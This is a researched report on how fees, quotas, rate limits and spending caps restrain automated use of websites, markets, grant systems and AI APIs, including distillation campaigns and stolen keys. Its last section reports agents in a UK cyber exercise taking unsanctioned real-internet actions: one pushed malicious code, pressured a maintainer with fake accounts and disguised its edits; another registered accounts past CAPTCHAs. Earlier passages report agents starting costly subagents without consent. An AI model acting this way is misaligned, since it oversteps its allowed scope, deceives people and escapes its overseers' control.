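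Reddit has since moved to restrict access further. MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026) reports that Reddit planned to retire its RSS feeds, which list new posts in a form that programs can read, in November 2026, and to close its old public API in March 2027. Reddit is also testing a version of the site for logged-in users only, as Twitter did in 2023. *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026) lists better advertising and scraping by AI among the reasons. Requiring a login would force scrapers of Reddit's own pages to get accounts. But Reddit is keeping its existing agreements, and scrapers can still collect its posts from Google's search results as long as Google shows them there.

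## Fees per request and quotas per person: crawlers, stock orders and grant applications

AI companies that didn't want to pay Reddit could take the same posts from ordinary web pages. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has been trying to put a price on web pages too. According to Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules*, more than 20% of web domains sit behind its network, so companies that won't pay have fewer sites to crawl. A Canadian stock-market regulator and a US research funder have also put fees or quotas on actions that programs had made easy.

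### What a crawl is worth

Search engines copy websites for free, but they send readers in return. EMARKETER's *Cloudflare marketplace lets websites charge AI bots for scraping* reports that Google fetched 14 pages for each visitor it sent to a website, OpenAI fetched 1,700 and Anthropic 73,000. PPC Land reports lower figures of 38,000 pages per visitor for Anthropic in July 2025 and 1,091 for OpenAI that summer.

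These ratios can change a lot while a company's crawling stays the same. If Anthropic had sent two visitors per 73,000 pages crawled instead of one, its ratio would have halved, although the extra visitor would be worth little to a publisher. The ratios also miss visitors whose software doesn't report where they came from.

The number of pages a crawler fetches for each visitor it sends suggests a rough price. Suppose a visitor is worth 2 cents to a site in advertising. Google then gives the site the equivalent of 0.14 cents for each page it fetches, while Anthropic, at 38,000 pages per visitor, gives it almost nothing. Charging Anthropic 0.14 cents a page would make its crawling worth about as much to the site as Google's. At that price, copying a site of 1.5 million pages would cost about $2,100, compared with $150 for sending the same requests through a cheap residential proxy. A site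 can therefore charge this price only to crawlers that would rather pay than disguise themselves.

### How pay-per-crawl works

Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes a system that must identify each crawler it bills. Each crawler's operator generates a pair of linked cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address that it registers with Cloudflare. The crawler signs every request with the secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the published key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. In Cloudflare's example, a signature covers the site's name, expires after an hour and contains a random value, all of which make a stolen signature hard to reuse.

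The payment itself takes two requests:

1. The crawler asks for a page.
2. Cloudflare answers with status code 402, "Payment Required", which websites had hardly ever used. A header called crawler-price gives the price.
3. The crawler asks again, adding a crawler-exact-price header that agrees to the amount.
4. Cloudflare sends the page with the usual code for success, 200, and a crawler-charged header that confirms the charge.

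A crawler can save a step by putting a crawler-max-price header in its first request. If it offers up to 3 cents and the site charges 1 cent, it gets the page and pays 1 cent. If the site charges 5 cents, it gets a 402 (Payment Required) response. Cloudflare adds up the charges, bills the crawler's operator and passes the money on to the site.

Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl (Private beta)* (2025), a December update, requires the crawler's signature to cover the price it offers, which was previously optional. This prevents anyone from altering the offer in transit or attaching an old signature to a new price. The update also lets sites make some pages free, such as the homepage, and gives crawlers a list of the sites that charge.

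The site can allow, charge or block each crawler. A crawler without a billing arrangement with Cloudflare can't pay, so charging it has the same effect as blocking it, except that its operator learns from the refusal that payment is possible. A crawler that poses as a person sends no signature, so Cloudflare has to catch it with ordinary bot detection, as it says it did with Perplexity.

EMARKETER pointed out at the start that Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl scheme relied on AI companies choosing to take part. The scheme was still in private beta in December 2025. When Cloudflare announced in July 2026 that it was moving to a different model, Conroy, in *Making AI search smarter*, called pay-per-crawl "a real start" but didn't say how many crawlers had paid or how much. Cloudflare would presumably have mentioned the payments if they had been large.

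### Blocking by default

A price matters only if the crawler can't get the page for free. In July 2025 Cloudflare announced that it would block AI crawlers by default unless they paid. A year later, Lee and Becker set out a more detailed policy that sorts crawlers by purpose. Search crawlers build an index, training crawlers collect text for AI models, and agents fetch pages for a particular person. From 15 September 2026, new sites would by default admit search crawlers but block training crawlers and agents on pages with advertising. Lee and Becker reasoned that an advertisement shows that the owner wanted a person to see the page. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* that the plan also covered free customers who hadn't changed their settings.

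Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and training. Under the July plan, a site that blocked training would also have blocked these crawlers and risked disappearing from Google's results.

Cloudflare backed away from this plan before the deadline. *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (Rijo, 2026) describes an August change under which a mixed crawler could keep its access if its operator disclosed more about how it used the pages. Sites with advertising would disallow training by default. In the version released on 15 September, the setting that disallows training blocks the training crawlers of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. It lets in the mixed crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft, with a request in robots.txt not to train on what they fetch (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI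 training*). Microsoft plans to follow the new rule from early 2027. A site can still block all three companies completely, but it then loses their search traffic.

About 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training crawlers, while under 1% block search crawlers. This is unsurprising, since a site loses far more visitors by blocking a crawler that sends one for every 14 pages it crawls than by blocking one that sends one for every 38,000. Sites therefore find it hardest to charge the company that sends them the most visitors.

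### Paying for use instead of crawling

Conroy argues for replacing pay-per-crawl because a crawl is a crude measure of value. An AI service might fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or fetch it every day and never use it. Cloudflare therefore began trials with two AI search companies. Ceramic.ai pays publishers when their pages appear in its search results, and You.com lets agents buy individual pieces of premium content as they need them. PPC Land notes that Cloudflare disclosed no prices for either.

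The replacement went into beta on 30 September 2026. Under Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026), AI companies report when they use a publisher's content, and Cloudflare bills them and pays the publishers. The obvious weakness is that the companies being billed count their own use, as Southern's summary in *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (2026) makes clear. A publisher can't see the answers that an AI service gives its customers. It could ask the service questions and check whether its pages appear in the reports, but that would catch only large gaps.

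Pay Per Use doesn't throttle crawling, though it may be a fairer way to pay writers. A company that fetches a million pages and uses ten owes money only for those ten. According to Conroy, more than half of the crawl traffic from well-behaved bots goes to pages that haven't changed since the last visit. A charge per crawl would give the bots' operators a reason to stop these visits.

Cloudflare hopes to prevent wasted visits by telling crawlers when a page has changed. *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI pays for these hints. If they eliminated every wasted visit, they would more than halve the traffic from such bots and save the crawlers' operators money. That might relieve an overloaded server more than any charge has so far, but only for crawlers whose operators care about the cost. The hints wouldn't have helped the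 North Carolina library, where crawlers were going through endless combinations of search filters.

### Payments without an account

Pay-per-crawl requires the crawler's operator to register and set up billing, which is burdensome when an agent needs only one page from a site it will never visit again. x402, an open protocol named after the status code, lets a program pay on the spot. The server answers a request with a price, the client pays and repeats the request with proof of payment, and the server supplies the page or data.

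Cloudflare opened a waiting list for a service that charges through x402 for web pages, datasets, APIs and the tools that agents use (Lohe, 2026, *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*). Clients pay in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually a dollar. Cloudflare checks the payment before passing the request to the site.

Each x402 request includes its own payment, so the seller doesn't need to know who the client is. As with other charges per action, using extra identities doesn't make requests cheaper. But x402 alone can't stop a client who is willing to pay from sending too many requests.

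The gateway entered a closed beta for sellers in the United States in September. Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) names three early sellers: Cloudflare's own AI Gateway, its trial partner Ceramic.ai, and Stocktwits, a social network for investors. They charge for model tokens, APIs and tools, not news articles. Cloudflare and Ceramic.ai have their own reasons to want the system to succeed, so their participation is weak evidence of demand.

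Counts of x402 payments wouldn't reliably measure real use either. A developer testing a service, or a promoter who wants it to look busy, can make 100,000 one-cent payments between their own wallets. This costs them only transaction fees, because they keep the $1,000. To separate real use from such payments, one would have to look at how much buyers with no connection to the seller spend, and whether they return after any free credits run out.

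### Canada's fee on trading messages

Stock trading provides the best evidence here on a fee for automated requests that certainly took effect. A trader can post an offer to buy or sell at a stated price, then change or cancel it until somebody accepts. Trading programs do this constantly. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, identified 94 heavy users of messages among 3,516 trader identities on the Toronto Stock Exchange. On average, each sent 250,000 messages and took part in about 5,000 trades a day. Together they sent 82% of all messages.

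The Investment Industry Regulatory Organization of Canada (IIROC), a non-profit regulator, watches the market for misconduct and bills the industry for the cost. Until April 2012 it divided the bill according to trading volume, so a trader could send any number of messages for free. It then began charging for messages as well, to pay for the computers that process them.

| | Before April 2012 | April 2012 |
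|---|---|---|
| Fee per trade | 2.2 cents | 5.5 cents |
| Fee per message | none | 0.022 cents |
| Daily bill for 5,000 trades and 250,000 messages | $110 | $330 |

Messages account for only $55 of the new daily bill, or about 1.1 cents a trade at 50 messages per trade. The exchange was paying traders a rebate of at least 62 cents when somebody accepted a typical 200-share offer. Yet the 94 heavy users cut their messages by 31% between March and April, which would have saved each about $17 a day at these rates.

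Malinova and colleagues attribute the strong response to uncertainty. IIROC divided its costs among traders after the month had ended, so in March nobody knew what a message would cost. If a few of the heaviest users had left, the rest would have had to cover their share. The fall in messages was therefore partly a response to what traders feared, and a fee announced in advance might have had less effect. Flanagan (2012) reports in *Canadian Regulation Fees Spark Debate* that speakers at a Toronto conference that May expected traders to adjust after the initial shock.

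The fee also made trading more expensive. The bid-ask spread, which is the gap between the best available buying and selling prices, widened by 9%. This added about 50 cents to a $10,000 trade for anyone who accepted the price on offer.

Many of the missing messages had been useful. Market makers offer to buy and sell at the same time and profit from the gap between the two prices. When news arrives, they have to change their prices quickly, or faster traders will accept the old ones and leave them with a loss. If each change costs money, they make fewer changes and widen the gap to protect themselves. The wider gap didn't fully make up for the losses on out-of-date offers.

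Small investors who accepted the price on offer did not pay significantly wider spreads, but those who posted their own offers lost more to better-informed traders, and their overall returns fell. Large institutions paid wider spreads, but their returns on orders where they accepted the price on offer almost doubled.

The comparison covers 248 companies over only two months. The fee applied to every share at once, so there was no untreated group, but Malinova and colleagues adjusted for market volatility and found no notable drop in US messages that April. They also cite a later study by Lepone and Sacco, which followed Chi-X, a smaller Canadian market, for 19 months and found the same widening. The opposite kind of change also fits this pattern, since programs traded more and trading costs fell when the New York Stock Exchange automated its quotes in 2003.

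Italy tried a narrower charge in 2013. It put a 0.02% tax on the value of orders that traders changed or cancelled within half a second, once these made up more than 60% of a trader's orders for the day. That is €1 on an order of €5,000, thousands of times Canada's fee per message. A market maker who needs to react to news within milliseconds can't avoid the tax, but a program that merely sends a lot of orders can do so by waiting six-tenths of a second before cancelling them.

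### Six grant applications a year

A per-person quota limits volume without charging anyone. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, announced one on 17 July 2025, according to University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132* (2025). NIH (2025) explains that AI tools had let some scientists submit more than 40 applications in a single round. Experts have to read each application, and AI hadn't made their time any less scarce.

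NIH now accepts at most six applications a year from any principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. New proposals, renewals and resubmissions all count, but training and conference grants don't. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* explains that NIH counts applications by when its advisory councils meet, so one due in late September counts towards the next year's six.

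Under the same policy, NIH refuses applications that AI has substantially written. NIH says it will use software to detect them, and a scientist caught after an award may lose the grant and face a misconduct investigation. Detection software misses some AI-written text and flags some human writing, but NIH can enforce the six-application quota without it by counting each scientist's applications.

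The quota also discourages scientists from sending in weak proposals, since each one leaves them with one fewer chance to submit a good one. If each application had a 20% chance of success, six would give a 74% chance of at least one grant, so most people would gain little from a seventh. Scientists who run several projects and need to resubmit after rejections lose the most, since each new attempt uses up another of the six.

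NIH expects the limit to affect relatively few people, so it may not reduce the total number of applications by much. Suppose that of 1,000 scientists, 990 submit two applications a year and ten submit 40. A quota of six per person cuts the total from 2,380 to 2,040, or 14%. If AI then makes applications so easy to write that all 1,000 scientists submit six, the total rises to 6,000 without anyone breaking the rule. A personal quota stops one person from flooding the reviewers, but it doesn't stop everyone from submitting a few more applications. The data to watch are therefore both the number of scientists who reach the limit and the number of applications per scientist below it.

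Amazon's limit on self-published books is much looser. In September 2023, after complaints about AI-written books, Amazon capped new titles at three a day for each account, which allows more than a thousand a year. The cap might stop a program from uploading hundreds of books overnight, but it does little against one that spreads its uploads over months. Amazon said at the time that it had seen no surge in new titles and that the cap would affect very few publishers.

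### Who can avoid a charge, and who can afford it

A Canadian trader can't easily avoid the message fee because the law requires every order to go through a licensed broker, each client with direct access to the exchange has its own identifier, and the fee applies on all Canadian markets. An NIH applicant can't get around the quota by inventing a second scientist with a university post, though a large laboratory could submit the seventh proposal under a colleague's name. A crawler can avoid payment more easily by dropping its signature, using a residential proxy or finding the same text on another site. This difference probably explains why a fee of a fiftieth of a cent changed what traders did within weeks, while publishers have had so much trouble getting paid for crawls.

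Identification has drawbacks, and so do charges that everyone actually pays. *The Batch*'s publisher, DeepLearning.AI, argues in *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up* that such charges will fall hardest on smaller and newer AI developers, since the large companies have already collected much of the web. At 0.14 cents a page, a billion pages would cost $1.4 million. A leading AI company could easily pay that, but few university groups could. Charges introduced in response to large companies' crawling would then protect those companies from new competitors.

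Bandara and colleagues reject a universal charge per query for related reasons. They think an agent should pay what the person it represents would pay, so an agent that reads a free article for one reader should pay nothing and face only a rate limit. Their paid tier is a subscription that meters model tokens instead of page views. The proposal is fairer to individuals, but site operators would again need a way to verify that 1,000 agents represent 1,000 people and not one company.

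Large intermediaries also gain from such schemes. Cloudflare decides which crawlers count as verified, blocks the ones that don't, and collects the money. Lee and Becker say openly that losing trusted status across a fifth of the web is meant to hurt. This gives small publishers bargaining power that none of them has alone, but it also makes anyone who wants to run a crawler depend heavily on one company's classification. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents the September arrangement as a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft, but a start-up with a mixed crawler has much less influence over such terms than those companies do.

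Lee and Becker concede that their trust system may cover only users who can accept the risks of being identifiable. They suggest that companies explore private rate limiting, which would let a site limit each client's requests without learning who the client is.

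## The limits AI companies set on their customers' agents

A website often can't tell whether a thousand agents work for a thousand people or for one company. The company that runs the agents' model can more easily tell, because every call to the model comes with a customer's credentials. Limiting those calls slows an agent on every website it uses, unless the agent's owner runs the model on their own machines.

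### Limits per minute and per month

Customers who use a model through an API pay for what they use. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company also limits the requests, input tokens (the text the model reads) and output tokens (the text it writes) that a customer can use per minute on most models, and enforces these limits with token buckets. Input stored from an earlier request doesn't count toward the input limit, so if 80% of a customer's input is stored, a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute lets through 10 million. This helps agents a lot, because they usually send the history of a task with every call.

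Anthropic counts output tokens toward a customer's rate limit as the model writes them. OpenAI counts either the maximum length the client allows for the answer or an estimate based on the request's length, whichever is larger. Refused requests also count, so an agent that retries constantly uses up its own limit.

OpenAI also limits how fast a customer's traffic can grow. Above 1 million input tokens a minute, it advises customers to add no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, growing to 40 million takes about two and a half hours. This would slow a customer who suddenly started thousands of agents, even if their allowance covered them all.

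Google caps how much a customer can spend in ten minutes as well as in a month. The table shows the lowest and highest standard paid tiers. The Anthropic figures are for Claude Opus 5.5, and the OpenAI figures are for its flagship models, as listed in *OpenAI API Rate Limits* (Cable, 2026).

| Company | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4,000 requests, 2 million input and 400,000 output tokens a minute; $500 a month | 13,000 requests, 10 million input and 2 million output tokens a minute; $200,000 a month |
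| OpenAI | 5,000 requests and 1 million tokens a minute | 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens a minute |
| Google | $10 per ten minutes; $250 a month | $200 per ten minutes; $20,000 to over $100,000 a month |

OpenAI and Google move customers to higher tiers automatically as they spend more. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI cut its tiers from five to three (OpenAI's *Changelog*). They now start at $5, $100 and $500 in total purchases, and the top threshold is half what it was, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI四连更！API最高档付费砍半，Auto-review全面免费* (2026). A customer can raise its token limit 40-fold by buying $500 of credit. Google's top tier requires $1,000 in payments and a 30-day wait after the first payment, which customers can't shorten by paying more.

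Limits this high don't prevent large bills. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens, so 40 million input tokens a minute would cost $4,800 an hour.

### Twenty agents on one allowance

Anthropic counts use by organisation, and OpenAI counts it by organisation and project. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* says that individual users don't get their own allowances. An extra agent doesn't get one either, whereas a crawler gets a new allowance from a website with each new IP address.

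Suppose an agent uses one of Anthropic's Fable models in the lowest standard tier. It makes three calls a minute. Each call sends 100,000 input tokens, 80,000 of which Anthropic has already stored, and returns an answer of 2,000 tokens.

| Per minute | One agent | Twenty agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 3 | 60 | 4,000 |
| Input tokens not already stored | 60,000 | 1.2 million | 500,000 |
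| Output tokens | 6,000 | 120,000 | 100,000 |

Twenty agents would need 2.4 times the input allowance, so they would slow to an average of 1.25 calls a minute each and together do the work of about eight agents at full speed. They would still use less than 1% of the request limit, which hardly affects agents that read this much.

If one of the twenty agents gets stuck in a loop, it can also use up the limit they share and block the others. Anthropic lets customers prevent this by dividing an organisation into workspaces with lower limits of their own.

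Limits are only partly shared, because most models have their own. In the lowest standard tier, the separate limits add up to 16.5 million input tokens a minute. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a customer using all of them would reach the $500 monthly cap in about half an hour, so the monthly cap is the stricter limit for agents spread over many models.

### Five-hour and weekly limits

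Subscribers pay a flat fee, so heavy use raises the company's costs but not its revenue. When Anthropic introduced weekly limits in August 2025, it cited subscribers who ran its coding agent, Claude Code, around the clock. One had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing on a $200 plan. Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

Many coding plans also have a five-hour limit. Suppose a plan allows 10 hours of one agent's work in each five-hour period and 60 hours a week. A subscriber who runs one agent nonstop won't reach the five-hour limit and will use up the week's allowance in two and a half days. A subscriber who runs twenty agents at once will use up each five-hour allowance in 30 minutes, then wait four and a half hours for the next. Both subscribers get the same amount of work done, but the five-hour limit spreads the load from the twenty agents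 over 25 and a half hours instead of three.

OpenAI removed a five-hour limit in summer 2026 and later brought it back. *‘A new renaissance of creativity’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company announced it would add a $500 plan and halve the usage included in its $200 plan, but promised not to reintroduce the five-hour limit on that plan. In October, someone on OpenAI's developer forum asked the company to relax five-hour limits at quiet times, which would make sense if the limits are there to protect capacity.

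Google's coding agent, Antigravity, measures usage against its quota by "compute effort". A subscriber complains in *Antigravity's usage quota is very restrictive* that this is less predictable than the 1,500 requests a day that an earlier Google tool allowed. Compute effort probably reflects Google's cost of serving a request better than a request count does, but subscribers can't easily estimate it before starting a task.

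In November 2026, version 1.5.17 of Antigravity's command-line program began deducting four times as much quota per token for custom agents as the previous version had, according to mascarenhas's GitHub bug report, *agy acp --agent &lt;custom-agent&gt; consumes 4x Gemini quota per token*. Google said the higher rate was a measure against abuse and reversed it.

On 1 December, Google reset everyone's Gemini quotas and clarified its terms, according to IT之家's *谷歌Antigravity为所有用户重置Gemini额度，允许从其他智能体框架调用AGY* (2026). Developers may call the unmodified Antigravity agent from other software, but they may not resell their allowance or use the agent merely to reach the model. These terms single out the uses Google objects to, unlike a fourfold charge on all custom agents.

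### Alerts and hard limits

OpenAI has switched between hard spending limits, which refuse further requests, and spending alerts, which notify the customer but let the agent carry on. In May 2024, Willison welcomed a monthly cap that would reject requests, because a public demo could then go viral without bankrupting its owner (*OpenAI: Managing your work in the API platform with Projects*). In October 2025, ea016's *OpenAI removed budget limits from their API* warned that customers could now get only alerts. *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project* quotes OpenAI's description of the monthly budget as a soft threshold. That left customers in the top tier with no cap below the tier's own $200,000 a month. OpenAI added hard limits again on 22 July 2026.

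Google introduced its first project spending caps in March 2026, seven months after a billing bug left some developers with bills above $70,000 for services they had never used (PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026)).

A hard limit can still let some extra spending through because, as OpenAI's *Spend limits* warns, enforcement isn't instantaneous. For a customer spending $80 a minute, a ten-minute delay would add $800, however low the limit. A hard limit can also shut down a product that people are using, so it's a good idea to set an alert below it. An alert alone is enough only if somebody will read it in time.

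### Agents in a loop

An Antigravity subscriber reports in *Antigravity 2.0 used an ENTIRE weeks quota on two simple UI's* that background agents got into loops while working on two basic menus. The subscriber had told the agent in written instructions to use tokens sparingly, but the loops stopped only when the weekly quota ran out. The subscriber couldn't use the tool for the rest of the week but didn't get a larger bill.

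A user of Cursor, another coding tool, reports in *Agent launches expensive Task subagents / high-tier models without explicit user consent* that an agent started subagents, or helper agents, on expensive models without asking. A staff member replied that this was a known issue. These are customers' own accounts, and the companies' logs might differ, but the staff member's reply supports the Cursor complaint.

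If a customer pays by use, an agent stuck in a loop keeps spending until it reaches a hard limit or somebody notices. In Google's lowest paid tier, a loop that spends as fast as Google allows reaches the $250 monthly cap in a little over four hours. In the highest tier, it can spend $1,200 an hour. At that rate it would spend $72,000 between Friday evening and Monday morning, although a $20,000 account cap would stop it in less than 17 hours. A $500 project cap set by the customer would stop it after about 25 minutes, plus any delay in enforcement.

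### Budgets in the agent's own software

If an organisation runs twenty agents, a limit on the whole organisation doesn't show which one is stuck in a loop. Agent software can give each agent its own limit on steps, time or spending. SatGate, which sells such limits, checks how much money an agent has left before passing each request to the model.

A maximum number of steps is easy to set but a poor guide to cost, because the agent rereads its history at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, the agent reads 2.55 million tokens over 50 steps and 10.1 million over 100, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples the reading. Stored input reduces the cost, since its price on GPT-6.1 Sol is a twentieth of the normal one.

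An agent can also get around a step limit by starting subagents. If an agent limited to 100 steps starts 20 subagents with the same limit, together they can take 2,100 steps. A spending budget that covers the agent and everything it starts would limit this extra work, as well as the cost of a switch to expensive models like the one at Cursor.

The budget has to be outside the agent's control. The Antigravity subscriber's request for restraint was only text, which the model could fail to follow. An agent that can edit its own settings may also be able to raise its limit.

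### Half-finished tasks

When an agent runs out of allowance, the changes it has already made remain. If it was renaming something in 40 files and had finished 25, the program may no longer run. If it had taken a website offline to update it, the website stays offline.

A one-minute wait does little harm, but a longer one can be harmful. In *162h lockout after minimal agentic session with 0% quota used* (2026), an Antigravity user reports being locked out for almost a week after a session that mostly read files. An agent's software may not distinguish a long wait from a short one. Anthropic sends error code 429 both when a customer exceeds a per-minute limit and when the customer reaches the monthly cap. The response for the monthly cap has no Retry-After header and carries a different message, but software that checks only the code will keep retrying, possibly for weeks.

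The software can save its progress after each step and keep some of the budget in reserve. With a $10 budget, it might start no new work after spending $9 and use the last dollar to finish or undo what it has begun. For per-minute limits, Anthropic and OpenAI report the remaining allowance in their response headers, so the software can slow down before they refuse a request.

### Whether the limits make agents safer

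All of these limits cap how much an agent uses its model, but they don't restrict what it does. An agent can delete a company's database with one cheap call. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they set limits partly to prevent abuse, but OpenAI's example of abuse is somebody flooding the API with requests.

A usage quota can discourage safety checks. In OpenAI's Auto-review feature, a second agent checks the first agent's planned actions for serious risks and for departures from what the user wanted. According to 机器之心, Auto-review used to count towards subscribers' usage, which gave them a reason to leave it off. In October 2026, OpenAI made it free for everyone who signs in with a ChatGPT account.

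The limits seem to depend mainly on capacity and profit. *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck* (Albergotti, 2026) connects OpenAI's new plans to a shortage of computing power. Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits and stopped lowering them at peak hours, according to its announcement in *Claude has increased its usage limits! Jump in!* (McCain). MindStudio attributed the higher limits to a deal for a data centre with 220,000 Nvidia chips, which let Anthropic serve more agents but don't make those agents safer.

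Competition pushes limits up too. In April 2026, OpenAI advertised more coding capacity per dollar than Claude Code, extended a double-usage offer and reset its users' limits (The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI introduces a new $100/month Pro tier* (2026)). In October it promised subscribers a clear improvement every day for 28 days, or a full usage reset on any day without one. This offer suggests that OpenAI doesn't rely on those limits for safety. Despite the competition, OpenAI halved the usage in its $200 plan that same month.

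The case for hard caps as a safety measure is that they work against faults nobody foresaw. A permission system blocks only the actions somebody thought to forbid, while a cap stops a loop whatever caused it. A cap also limits some kinds of repeated harm. If an agent calls its model once for each email it sends, at a cent a call, a $50 cap stops it after 5,000 emails, but the cap doesn't limit emails sent by a script the agent writes.

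A cap protects better the closer it is to what the agent normally spends. An agent that spends $5 a day needs $150 a month. Google's $250 cap is less than twice that amount, while Anthropic's $200,000 cap is more than 1,300 times it. Because the companies raise their caps as customers spend more, a growing customer gradually loses this protection unless it sets a lower cap of its own.

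## Multiplied accounts, stolen keys and limits tied to persons

An AI company counts usage by account, so its limits fail when one customer opens thousands of accounts or uses somebody else's. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies wanted the answers for distillation, training a weaker model on the output of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic said this copying broke its terms of service, and it doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

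### 670 exchanges per account

Sixteen million exchanges through 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account. Anthropic didn't say how long this took, but an agent making three calls a minute would reach that number in under four hours. Any limit low enough to stop accounts like these would have been too low for ordinary customers.

The companies didn't need so many accounts to stay within the rate limits. In Anthropic's current lowest tier, which allows 4,000 requests a minute, one account could make 16 million requests in less than three days. The tier's $500 monthly spending cap is tighter. If an exchange costs one cent, $500 pays for 50,000, so 320 accounts could have made all 16 million within a month. Most of the accounts beyond those 320 were probably spares or camouflage. Anthropic says that when it banned one account, a new one took its place, and that a single proxy network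 ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing the copying with other customers' requests.

The average also covers large differences between the companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Moonshot made 3.4 million through hundreds of accounts, according to Anthropic, which implies an average of at least 3,400 per account.

Anthropic noticed the campaigns by comparing accounts. DeepSeek's accounts sent similar traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods. More generally, variations of one prompt would arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic then used IP addresses and request details to work out who was behind the campaigns. It caught MiniMax while the copying was under way, and saw the company redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24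 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic based the attribution mostly on its own records, though it says other companies had seen some of the same actors. It competes with the three accused companies and used the case to argue for US limits on chip exports. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. China's Ministry of Commerce later rejected a separate US accusation about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model and argued that distillation is common in both countries (CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*).

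Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes a June letter in which Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba. By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese labs, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). It also attributed to Alibaba 151 million exchanges between May and July, a period that overlaps with the one in the letter (The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*).

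| Accused | Accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 in total |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | almost 25,000 | 28.8 million | about 1,150, or 26 a day |
| Alibaba, busiest day between May and July | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | up to 860 in a day |

Many people send a chatbot 26 messages on a working day. A coding agent could easily send 860, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, but few people do. If Anthropic had capped every account at 500 exchanges a day, Alibaba could have matched its busiest day with 6,000 accounts, far fewer than it had allegedly used in the spring. The cap would also have stopped an honest customer's agent after less than three hours of steady work.

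### Keys that somebody else pays for

A thief who steals an API key can use an existing customer's allowance and good record, and the provider bills the customer. Sysdig, a cloud security company, described an early case in *LLMjacking* (2024) and estimated that such a theft could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. Thieves also resell access. In 2025, Microsoft accused a group it calls Storm-2139 of collecting customers' exposed credentials for Microsoft's AI services and selling access to those services.

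Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) links more recent thefts to ShinyHunters, a loose group of criminals who steal data and demand payment not to leak it. They took AI keys during several break-ins and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. One member also downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code, so finding each additional key took almost no effort.

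A price deters only the people who pay it. A thief with a stolen key, like a spammer with hijacked computers, pays almost nothing per action, so raising the price only makes the theft more expensive for the victim. The victim's own spending limits still help. At Sysdig's rate, a thief would need just over four days to reach the $200,000 monthly cap of Anthropic's highest tier. If the customer normally spends $5 a day and has set a hard limit of $10 a day, three weeks of theft can't cost more than $210. But that may be enough for a thief who wants to break into a few companies rather than resell access in bulk.

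### An agent that opened its own accounts

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise on a simulated network 122 times, using agents from several companies. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)).

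In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It then created several fake accounts and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code. AISI (2026) said in its October account that nobody came to real harm.

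Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It was trying to finish the exercise, and in some runs a faulty prompt made that seem impossible by legitimate means. The other model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, registered accounts with six providers of domain-name and tunnelling services, which can make a program on a private machine reachable from the internet. It got past four CAPTCHAs while doing so, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

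The incident shows that an agent can get itself new identities when they seem useful, without help from its operator. Per-account limits are based on the assumption that somebody has to decide to cheat, and nobody did in this case. However, one incident can't show how often agents get themselves new identities. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and most of the actions came from a single line of activity.

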